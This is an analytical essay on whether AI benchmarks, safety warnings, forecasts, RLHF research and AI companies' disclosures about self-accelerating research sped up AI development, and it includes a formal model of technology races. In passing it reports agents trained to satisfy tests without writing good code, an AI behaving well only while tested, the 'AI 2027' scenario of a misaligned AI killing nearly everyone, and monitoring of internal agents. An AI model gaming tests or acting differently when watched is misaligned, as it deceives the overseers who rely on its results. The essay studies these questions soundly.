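According to METR (2026), companies already train their models extensively on tasks that a computer can grade. To keep a benchmark of such tasks from overstating a model's usefulness, an evaluator would have to make the tasks more realistic than the companies' own, which is hard.

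In March 2026 METR reported that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the benchmark. That would be expected if companies had trained agents to satisfy tests, but it doesn't establish that they trained on this benchmark. Passing a test is weak evidence that code is tidy or fits the rest of a project, so an agent that had never trained on such tests could fall short in the same way.

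The time horizon may be easier to push up than its reputation suggests. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 of METR's tasks were in the range from one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 mostly fell, so each task made up about 7 per cent of that range. METR had also published descriptions of the kinds of tasks it used, many of them hacking contests and machine learning problems, and a company could commission similar ones from a data supplier. The estimates were very uncertain in any case. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

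The post does not accuse companies of doing this to improve their scores, and says they probably had other reasons to train for these skills. METR chose its subjects partly for the same reasons. In *47* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, METR researcher David Rein says METR concentrates on software, hacking and AI research because they bear most on catastrophic risk, developers already focus on them, and they are easier to score. The overlap between METR's tasks and companies' training is therefore poor evidence that they were following METR.

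Someone who apparently works at a leading AI company wrote that the company had its own reasons to care about long tasks and AI research, unrelated to METR's benchmark. An employee has an interest in saying this, but it is plausible, since an agent that can work for a day without help is worth more to customers than one that stops after ten minutes.

Training on a benchmark may also do little to speed up AI. If a model has memorised the answers to public problems, its score rises but it gets no better at anything else, and the main harm is that officials overestimate it. The training speeds up AI only if practice on the test tasks makes the model better at other work, or if the scores help researchers choose better methods.

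### Whether any of this changed the pace

The timing of METR's trend is some evidence that the graph didn't have a large effect. Rein told AXRP that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every four months from 2024 onwards. METR saw the faster rate in a draft from December 2024, three months before it published anything, so the graph can't have started it. In September 2025 Rein said that the four-month rate had predicted new models' time horizons better than the seven-month rate. He also called it "pretty sketchy" to fit two lines to 10 or 15 models. With so few points, a small speedup after publication would be impossible to see.

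An effect from public benchmarks in general is harder to rule out. SWE-bench appeared shortly before the faster trend began, and researchers may well have improved their agents by competing on it. But OpenAI also released its first reasoning model in 2024. Cotra's grants are a less likely cause, because she made them in late 2023 and early 2024, and many teams would still have been building their benchmarks for much of that year.

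Companies could also have made such tests themselves. Rein estimated that METR spent between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars paying people to attempt its main set of tasks. Writing the tasks cost more, but a company that spends billions on AI can afford both. Some were willing to pay outsiders for tests too. Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* asked for tests of long tasks and of whether a model could carry out a whole research project on its own.

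Suppose public benchmarks gave companies a useful set of training tasks three months before they would have made an equally good one, and one twentieth of progress depended on those tasks. Later systems would then arrive 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 days sooner. The speedup would be close to zero if companies already had such tasks, and could be much larger if the scores also brought in new investors, though the evidence is weakest for that effect.

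If the graph's main effect were to draw investment into self-improving AI, the METR employee said, companies would ask METR how to make their models better at working alone, business customers would choose models by time horizon, and company plans would emerge to reach 16 hours by a particular quarter. Chip makers probably sped up their industry in this way, by planning each generation around Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling. METR would know if companies were asking it for such advice, but the public would probably hear of a private sales negotiation or an internal plan only through a leak.

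## Whether public warnings and forecasts draw people and money into AI

Anyone who warns that AI may become powerful enough to endanger everybody is also telling investors and governments how powerful it may become, and some of those investors and governments may decide they should build it first. Engineers can't apply such a warning to their work, as they could a prompting trick or a set of test tasks, so if it speeds up AI, it does so by attracting people and money.

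### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky founded MIRI and has warned for about twenty years that advanced AI would end in disaster. According to the text of the tweet in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman's reasons were that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

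The claim about DeepMind is the easiest to check. According to a New York Times profile, reprinted by DT Next as *DoomsdAI*, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010, and Thiel became the company's first major backer. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* says more cautiously that he "played a role" in the introduction.

Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, spent a year trying to get invited to the Singularity Summit, a conference that Thiel funded, because he wanted one minute of Thiel's time, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*. He spoke there in August 2010. He also spent a year preparing a remark about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, because he knew that Thiel loved chess. According to Business Insider, he used it at a party at Thiel's house, and Thiel met the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.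 Hodson writes that Thiel invested £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised, which is about the same amount at the exchange rates of the time. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, credits Luke Nosek of Founders Fund, Thiel's investment firm, with championing the deal, according to a podcast summary by Shortform (2026).

These accounts are compatible. Yudkowsky could have made the introduction, Hassabis could have pitched the company, and Nosek could have argued for it inside the firm. MIRI, under an earlier name, also organised the Singularity Summit, so people who worried about AI helped bring DeepMind to its first large investor. But Thiel didn't need them to persuade him that AGI mattered. At the 2009 summit, he had said his biggest fear was that the Singularity, runaway growth in machine intelligence, would take too long to arrive.

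How much the introduction sped things up depends on whether Hassabis could have found the money elsewhere. Mallaby says most people then saw AI as a dead end, which suggests few other investors would have been interested. But Hassabis spent a year pursuing one investor, so he would probably have pursued others.

In some versions of the story, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, also backed DeepMind from the start. He corrected this in the discussion of *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. His fund missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

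The claim about OpenAI rests mainly on Altman's word. The profile and The Spectator both quote him, so neither confirms it independently. He is a good witness to his own decision, but he was answering a public critic and did not explain what Yudkowsky had done. Elon Musk, another co-founder, gave a different reason in a tweet quoted by Fortune (2023). He wrote that OpenAI was meant as a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014.

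The two reasons may be connected. The podcast episode *The Scouts* recounts a 2015 meeting between AI builders such as Hassabis and people worried about AI, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Musk. It took place after that purchase and before the founding of OpenAI, which Musk helped to start despite his worries. Some people who share Yudkowsky's fears don't regret OpenAI's founding, because they expected AGI to come from finance or from a company with no interest in safety.

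There is better evidence that Yudkowsky got people interested in AI. The journalist who profiled him for the New York Times writes of routinely meeting employees of top AI companies who say that Yudkowsky's long Harry Potter fan fiction inspired their choice of career. Some of those people work on safety, and others might have gone into AI anyway, since the field was growing and paid well. Altman's "more than anyone else" is a much larger claim, and nothing in the funding history supports it.

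### Which messages are risky when heard alone

In a 2023 essay on his site, Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky described how a warning about AI can backfire. To get a friend to worry about AI, you have to convince her that it could become extremely powerful within her lifetime, and that building it too quickly could be catastrophic. You start with its power, because the danger makes no sense without it. That part is also easier to understand, so she may accept it, never fully take in the danger, and set out to make sure that people she trusts build powerful AI first.

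Karnofsky called her way of thinking the competition frame, in which the main question is who builds powerful AI. In the caution frame, the main question is whether a race would leave everyone worse off. The two often lead to opposite policies. Someone in the competition frame may want to fund a national AI project, while someone in the caution frame would try to negotiate with the countries the project is meant to beat. Karnofsky saw some merit in both, but expected people to overrate competition. He worried most about governments, especially national security officials, who are used to thinking about staying ahead of other countries.

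He thought it was risky to spread only the message that AI will be enormously important, perhaps soon, or only the message that AI is dangerous, with little explanation of how. The second message can have the same effect as the first, because "dangerous" suggests "powerful". Someone left with only a vague or mistaken idea of the danger may also see one problem solved and conclude that it is safe to go at full speed.

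He preferred messages that explain why winning the race might not help. He most wanted people to understand that a misaligned AI could turn against its own makers as readily as against their rivals. He also wanted them to know that an AI system might behave well only while people were testing it, so reassuring tests could mislead. His list also included the messages that developers should demonstrate safety before they deploy a system, that alignment research is valuable, and that companies may have to act against their commercial interests.

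These ideas take longer to explain. Karnofsky advised having repeated conversations with people who already trust the speaker, rather than spreading viral messages, so that listeners could defend their view in a detailed argument. A reader complained that Karnofsky's essay itself relied on five or ten others for its concepts. A journalist or a minister will usually hear the short version, whatever the author intended.

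Karnofsky said he had seen his story play out in several significant cases, but he felt he shouldn't name them, so nobody else can examine them. He disagreed with the view that raising awareness had so far done more harm than good by increasing investment. The history of OpenAI raises a problem that his advice does not solve. Musk had heard the argument about danger at length, from the people who made it best. A listener can accept the whole warning and still conclude that, since someone will build AGI, it should be somebody careful, and more explanation won't necessarily change their mind.

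### Two forecasts of automated AI research

*Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, focuses largely on competition. Aschenbrenner had recently left OpenAI, where he worked on alignment. He estimated that the computing power used for the best models and the efficiency of their algorithms were each growing by a factor of about 3.2 a year, for a combined gain of roughly tenfold. On that trend, he thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. Companies could then run vast numbers of automated AI researchers, which might fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, AI companies to guard their secrets much better, and the government to prepare to take charge.

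Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, published *AI 2027* with four colleagues in April 2025. It is a similar story, told month by month. An invented American company uses AI agents to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models, and the company then finds signs that its newest system is misaligned. In one ending the company races on and the AI kills nearly everyone, while in the other the company slows down and people keep control.

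Investors clearly responded to Aschenbrenner. He started an investment firm with backing from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and by August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that it managed more than $1.5 billion. This is the clearest case of investment following one of these texts, but it is a poor measure of how much the essay sped up AI. A fund that buys shares on the stock market pays the previous owner, not the company. It helps the company only indirectly, by raising the share price, which makes it easier for the company to raise new money. The backers also already knew a great deal about AI, and Aschenbrenner's judgement may have attracted them more than anything they learned from the essay.

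Aschenbrenner's influence on policy is harder to establish. Ivanka Trump publicly recommended his essay in September 2024, which shows that it reached people close to power. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Aschenbrenner had expected the government to do something similar, but the commission studies competition with China and could have arrived at the idea without him.

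The best-known reader of *AI 2027* is Vice President JD Vance, who told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI got out of hand. Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on if America stopped. That is the main argument for racing, and he gave it after reading a story in which racing leads to extinction. But he already favored racing before *AI 2027* came out. Two months earlier, in February 2025, he had told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI.

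Aschenbrenner mostly answers the charge of fuelling a race in the essay itself. He thought a race with China was coming anyway, and that a comfortable American lead would leave time to make AI safe, whereas a narrow one would force both sides to cut corners. This answer is coherent if the race really is inevitable. But if enough officials believe it is because influential people keep telling them so, the forecast helps cause the race.

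*AI 2027* presents its scenario as a prediction, not a recommendation, and says it does not endorse many of the choices made even in the ending where people survive. In the scenario, the catastrophe results directly from racing, so a reader can't easily take in the power of AI without its danger. This is close to what Karnofsky had asked for. Vance's response suggests it may not be enough for a reader who thinks mainly about the rival country.

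### Whether human feedback made ChatGPT possible

Alignment researchers have also helped to build products. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method Christiano had helped to develop. In RLHF, one model learns from people's ratings to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains another model to give answers that the first scores highly. Leake had given RLHF as her example of safety research that sped up AI.

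Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), published eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, defended the work he did on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He had wanted to study harder problems, such as how people could supervise an AI system whose work they couldn't fully judge. But most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, and he thought they would take the harder problems seriously only after someone had made the simple version work.

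He gave several reasons to think the harm was small. He argued that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF, so companies could have made useful products without it. Other people would also have become more likely to develop RLHF as it became more valuable. He also thought that keeping models hard to use would create an overhang, and compared doing so to opposing improvements to the tax code so that the public will hate taxes more.

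Habryka found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He said that Anthropic, where many of the same people worked, was the only other capabilities-focused lab to have built its own RLHF system. If other labs had not copied the method in the years since its publication, he thought it was hard to argue that they had been about to invent it.

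Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was designed for conversation, because anyone could easily use it, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. Another commenter agreed that the free chat window explained most of the excitement. A third had found conversations with an earlier OpenAI model unimpressive, but thought ChatGPT was already clearly better on the day it came out.

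Comparing two OpenAI models didn't settle how well a chatbot would have done without any human ratings. The older model, text-davinci-002, had learned by imitation, while its successor, text-davinci-003, had also gone through reinforcement learning against a model of human preferences. Christiano had seen only a modest difference between them. But readers pointed out in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that text-davinci-002 had learned partly from answers that human reviewers rated highly, so it too had used human feedback. OpenAI might also have changed the training data between the two models.

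Another test came in February 2023, when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that called itself Sydney and became hostile to some users. Habryka took this as evidence that imitation was not good enough for a commercial product. A commenter agreed, pointing out that average scores on ordinary questions are a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to make it misbehave. This is a good objection to Christiano's comparison, because a company may lose more from a few ugly conversations than it gains from slightly better answers. But Habryka was relying on Gwern's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney, and the chatbot could also search the web, which gave users another way to manipulate it.

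One reader objected to Christiano's defence that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, his work had no benefit either. Christiano answered that most scientific work matters because it makes something happen sooner. That is right, but the same reasoning applies to the harm. He also conceded that the research could have waited. He had expected more ambitious methods of supervision to start working on fairly small models, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He thought the strongest criticism of his record was that people worried about safety had helped to train language models at all.

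### From dollars to weeks

The two men disagreed less once they considered total investment in AI. Habryka guessed that it was $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so another $10 billion would add 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano accepted this estimate. He estimated that a lasting increase of this size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and a one-year increase by less than a week. Allowing for other effects, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

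Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought that money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment, and so would count for three to five times as much. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had completely changed the race between companies. If RLHF caused half of the effect, it accounts for four to eight weeks by Habryka's figures and half a week to two weeks by Christiano's, though Christiano would have attributed less than half to RLHF.

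Christiano later added a footnote with a "wild" guess that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These estimates are consistent with each other, since 0.3 per cent of the four years from 2017 to 2020 is about four days. He thought this put him among the hundred people who had most accelerated AI, but not the top ten.

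Another estimate starts from when the public would otherwise have noticed how good language models were. Christiano thought this would probably have happened when OpenAI released GPT-4, 104 days after ChatGPT. If one twentieth of progress depended on that attention, ChatGPT brought later systems forward by about five days; if one fifth did, by about three weeks. These figures are close to Christiano's range, but they assume that GPT-4 would have had the same effect without a popular chatbot to put it in.

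Both men thought other effects might matter more than the number of weeks. Habryka was more worried that Google and Microsoft would now compete to build AGI, and would make regulation harder. Christiano thought an early awakening might even help, since few people had been working to reduce the risk before it. Another participant suggested that large companies might welcome rules that small competitors could not afford to follow, and that a public shaken by sudden progress would be more willing to support such rules.

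ChatGPT drew far more attention to AI than the warnings did. People had been describing GPT-3's abilities in public since the summer of 2020. A UBS estimate cited in the discussion put ChatGPT's users at 100 million in January 2023, two months after its release. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after seeing that figure. If ChatGPT mainly brought people's beliefs into line with what language models could already do, more than two years of writing had failed to do so. It therefore seems unlikely that one more essay in 2022 would have attracted nearly as much investment.

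Investment totals can't show how much any single text contributed. Habryka thought AI investment could vary by about 50 per cent from year to year, depending on the market and on which products succeeded. On his estimate of the total, that is a swing of at least $100 billion, and even the whole $1.5 billion managed by Aschenbrenner's firm would be too small to notice within it. The total also depends on what is counted. One commenter thought the big technology companies could not usefully spend more than about $50 billion between them in 2023. Habryka's $10 billion would be a 20 per cent increase on that figure, compared with 2 to 5 per cent on his own total.

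The order of events also does little to show whether the forecasts drew investment. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, before GPT-3, ChatGPT or either forecast, and invested billions more later. By the time *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* came out, investors could already see ChatGPT's sales and try newer models. An investor who read one of the forecasts and then bought shares might have bought them anyway. To isolate a forecast's effect, we would need to know what similar investors did without reading it, or find a record of a decision it changed. Vance's interview and Aschenbrenner's fund show who was reading the forecasts, but neither provides that comparison.

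## What AI companies withhold and disclose about AI that speeds up AI research

In March 2023 Anthropic wrote in a statement of its views on AI safety that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It said it would also be careful about demonstrating what its strongest models could do. In June 2026 it published internal figures on how much its model Claude was helping to build the next Claude. OpenAI released similar figures in September, and both companies argued that the public needed this information.

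### Safety reasons and commercial reasons for silence

OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month as Anthropic's statement. The GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size, training data, training method and computing power, though the GPT-3 paper had given much of this information. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

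In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had also tightened its rules and now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, largely to protect its competitive position. DeepMind had waited longer to publish its paper on the language model Gopher, about nine months by Cottier's estimate, but he suspected that it did so for safety.

A company might withhold a training method because it worries about competitors or because it worries about acceleration, so withholding one is weak evidence for either motive. Whether the company publishes its test results is better evidence. A company that worries only about competitors will advertise high scores to bring in customers, while one that worries about acceleration has a reason to withhold them too, because they attract investment. OpenAI published GPT-4's exam results and sold access to the model while withholding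 its training method, which fits Sutskever's account. Anthropic's promise to be careful with demonstrations is harder to explain commercially, although the company started selling Claude that same month.

### What Anthropic published

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. Anthropic said it had not reached that point. It reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, compared with a few per cent before February 2025, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

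Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their value. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as with no AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

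Some of its other evidence came from tests with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster without changing the result. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warned that these multiples depend on how inefficient the original code is, so they don't mean the company can train a real model 52 times as fast.

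In another experiment, Claude agents worked on the safety problem of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance (0 per cent) and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers (100 per cent). Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

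Anthropic also tested whether Claude could judge what to try next. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a person had taken a wrong turn, and showed models only the work up to that point. In 64 per cent of cases, another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than what the person had done. But in 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 per cent of the time. If real work contained equal numbers of both kinds of moment, Claude would have the better idea about 42 per cent of the time, but nobody outside the company knows the actual proportions.

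In September Anthropic added a measure of how autonomously Claude works on the company's AI research and development, which it plans to update regularly. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the measure uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement at level 0 to full autonomy at level 5. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, and concluded that Claude did 26 per cent of this work at level 4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It found no work at level 5.

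A quarter of the work is not the same as a quarter more progress. By Amdahl's law, which Anthropic cites in its June account, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the whole. If Claude did that 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would go

1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to check what it does. Anthropic has already found that its engineers' reviews of new code have become a bottleneck.

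### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared eleven days before Anthropic's new measure. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

Most of OpenAI's figures describe how much its staff use AI agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. For each day of human work, agents ran for a combined 3.1 eight-hour days. Each experimenter was also running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company acknowledged that it also had far more computing power by then.

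OpenAI also reported that the agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may have made the agents look better or worse than they were. It said that research as a whole would probably not speed up as much as one would expect from these numbers.

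These results are hard to compare with Anthropic's because OpenAI mostly counted money, hours and experiments, while Anthropic estimated what share of the work Claude leads. But OpenAI sorted its agents' work using Epoch AI's list of research tasks, so the two companies share some categories.

### What competitors and investors could use

Anthropic's June account and OpenAI's both leave out how the company trained its models to do this work, but they reveal something about how to use them. Anthropic has a copy of Claude review every proposed change to its code, and estimated that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. OpenAI found its agents especially good at fixing research infrastructure, and one team stopped holding help sessions because so few people came.

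An engineer at another company could copy these practices, but the strongest competitors also have capable agents, and their staff would discover the same practices within weeks. The figure of $600 a day may be more useful to a rival than any of the practices, because a research manager can show it to whoever sets the budget.

Investors could learn more, and the companies stood to gain from telling them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, noted that Anthropic published its June account as it prepared to sell shares to the public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. A claim that its product can speed up its own development is a frightening warning, but it is also an attractive sales pitch. The claim may still be true, and Anthropic included caveats that weaken the pitch. But because the company stood to gain, its willingness to publish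 isn't evidence that it was putting safety first.

Other figures give competitors almost no help in building better agents. Mint reports that Anthropic devoted about 6 per cent of its research computing power to safety in one week in July. It also reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. According to Mint, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of the agents' activity for further review each week, and about 50 of those reach a person. An official could use these numbers to decide whether the company has enough people watching its agents.

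Anthropic and OpenAI both want such reporting to become normal. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* says Anthropic urged other leading developers to publish similar measurements, and OpenAI wants governments to require it. OpenAI had already said in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). OpenAI was warning that AI might speed up without outsiders knowing, whereas the fear in 2023 had been that sharing information would speed it up.

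### The case against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, argued against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025). He guessed that the public typically learns of a new capability three to nine months after a company develops it. He expected the delay to grow once companies could automate their own research, because their leaders would fear public anger, tougher competition and being shut down.

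He thought this would leave a few dozen people to decide whether the most powerful system in the world was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials to decide which of their worries to take seriously. They would be in a hurry and want to believe their methods had worked, and hardly anyone outside could correct them. Even if the system did what they wanted, they would have unprecedented power and a strong temptation to keep it.

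Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would set off a race that the least careful developer would win. He changed his mind because he came to think rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expected the Chinese government to find out through spies, and pointed out that the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Under his proposal, a company that reached certain benchmark scores would publish the best results of its internal models and let at least ten thousand outside researchers use those models under close monitoring. It would also publish its argument that the models are safe and allow employees to criticise that argument in public without permission. He estimated that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the safety argument. He doesn't want companies to release their models' weights.

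A reader replied that American companies probably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they may learn more from such disclosures than a foreign government would. The proposed measures would show competitors which line of research works and help them justify very large investments. Competitors could also train their own models on the internal models' outputs, if they obtained those outputs through the outside researchers.

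Someone else answered that people in the industry and investors basically know what is happening already, while officials and the public don't, and can dismiss a rumour as hype until a credible source confirms it. He thought a rule that applied to every company should be judged by whether it made the companies safer as a group, for example by leading them to spend more on safety, and not by how much the first company to speak would lose.

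The first reader was sympathetic but said that compulsory sharing might slow progress by weakening companies' reasons to invest, an effect Bostrom described in 2017. The reader added that it might be better for information to flow from reckless companies to careful ones than the other way round, and that a rule binding everyone cannot ensure this.

Much of the disagreement is about which facts the companies would reveal. Test scores and a safety argument mainly inform people who have no access to the models. Wide access to the models would give outsiders far more to check, but it would also give competitors far more to copy. The 2026 disclosures are much more cautious than Kokotajlo's proposal, since they consist of figures that the companies chose and calculated themselves. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans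 to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could check the figures without Anthropic having to publish the details behind them.

Automation may make secrets easier to keep. A company that uses AI agents in place of junior researchers has fewer people who might leak information, and it can monitor everything the agents write. But it still has to raise money, which is easier with a public product, and it can't hide a very large data centre. If an employee warns of dangerous progress, outsiders may dismiss the warning as another exaggeration about AI. If measurements were published regularly, outsiders could compare the warning with them.

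### A formal model of what rivals do when they know

Kokotajlo assumed that rivals would race hard whatever they knew. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied what happens if rivals' knowledge does affect their behavior.

In their model, two states compete to build a dangerous technology. Each has a research capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is

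*k* = *x* − *s*.

The first state wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)).

The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both sides equally. Each state values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's success at 1 − *η*, where *η* is the enmity between them. If *η* is 1, each state considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

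The number *m* measures how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably the better performer wins. If one state leads by 0.25, it wins 56 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 82 per cent when *m* is 6, and 99 per cent when *m* is 20. Races tend to be indecisive early on, when success depends on luck and nobody knows which approach will work. They become more decisive when the path is clear, for example when the new technology is an improved version of an old one.

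The paper compares a private condition, in which each state knows only its own capability, with a public one, in which each also knows the other's. It also considers a third condition, in which neither state knows even its own capability, and finds it at least as safe as the private one.

This example assumes that the race is so decisive that the better performer always wins, and uses *η* = 0.9 and *μ* = 1.44, the values in the paper's main comparison. In the private condition, the best choice of safety for a state with capability *x* is *x* / (1 + *η*). A state with a capability of 1.2 chooses 1.2 / 1.9 = 0.63, whatever its opponent. In the public condition, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *η*, capped at 1.

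| Capabilities of the two states | Risk of disaster if private (%) | Risk of disaster if public (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.1 | 37 | 89 |
| 1.2 and 0.3 | 37 | 0 |

When the stronger state can see that its rival is just behind, it gives up nearly all its safety, because any more caution would lose it the race. When it can see that the rival is far behind, it can be completely safe and still win. Publicity therefore makes close races much more dangerous and lopsided races much less dangerous. Averaged over every possible pair of states, the two effects almost cancel in this extreme case, and the risk is just under 50 per cent with or without publicity.

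The danger in close races shrinks quickly when luck plays a larger part. If two states know that they are equally capable, the payoffs above imply that each chooses

*s* = 2 / (*ηm*),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With *η* at 0.9, two equal states take an 89 per cent risk when *m* is 20 and a 63 per cent risk when *m* is 6, but no risk at all when *m* is 2. Cutting corners then adds so little to a state's chance of winning that it isn't worth the risk of a disaster.

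In the private condition, most of the danger comes from weak states, which take risks because they think they are probably behind. They also become more careful as *m* falls, but more slowly. With the values above, the private condition is riskier when *m* is below 6 and the public condition is riskier when it is above 6. So revealing capabilities adds to the danger only in highly decisive races where states' capabilities vary widely enough.

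The paper gives examples of both effects. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without proving that it had them. The United States believed it was behind and rushed to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But the launch of Sputnik in 1957 publicly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months.

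The model doesn't cover acceleration itself, because each state's capability is fixed and a disclosure can't teach the other side a method or bring it more money. It has two competitors instead of several companies, each chooses its safety level once, and neither can decide whether to reveal what it knows. A company's blog post also falls between the private and public conditions, since rivals see only the figures the company selects. In a summary of the paper for a general audience, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

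Applying the model to AI in 2026 would require knowing how decisive the race is. Anthropic argues that most progress now comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, the path is fairly clear and the race may be decisive enough for publicity to be dangerous. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on *m*, but a disclosure about self-improving AI may change what rivals believe about it. A company that says its AI will soon build better AI implies that a small lead could grow into a large one. The paper warns that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress could increase the risk in this way.

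### Slowing the work itself

In September 2026 leaders of AI companies began asking for slower development, which rules about publication cannot bring about. According to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), when OpenAI published its figures on AI's role in its research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules. The following weekend Dario Amodei published an essay calling for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development.

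They disagreed about who should set the pace. Ghaffary reports that Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argued that companies would pace themselves safely. President Trump rejected new rules and called fears about AI "a hoax". Other critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of the leading companies.

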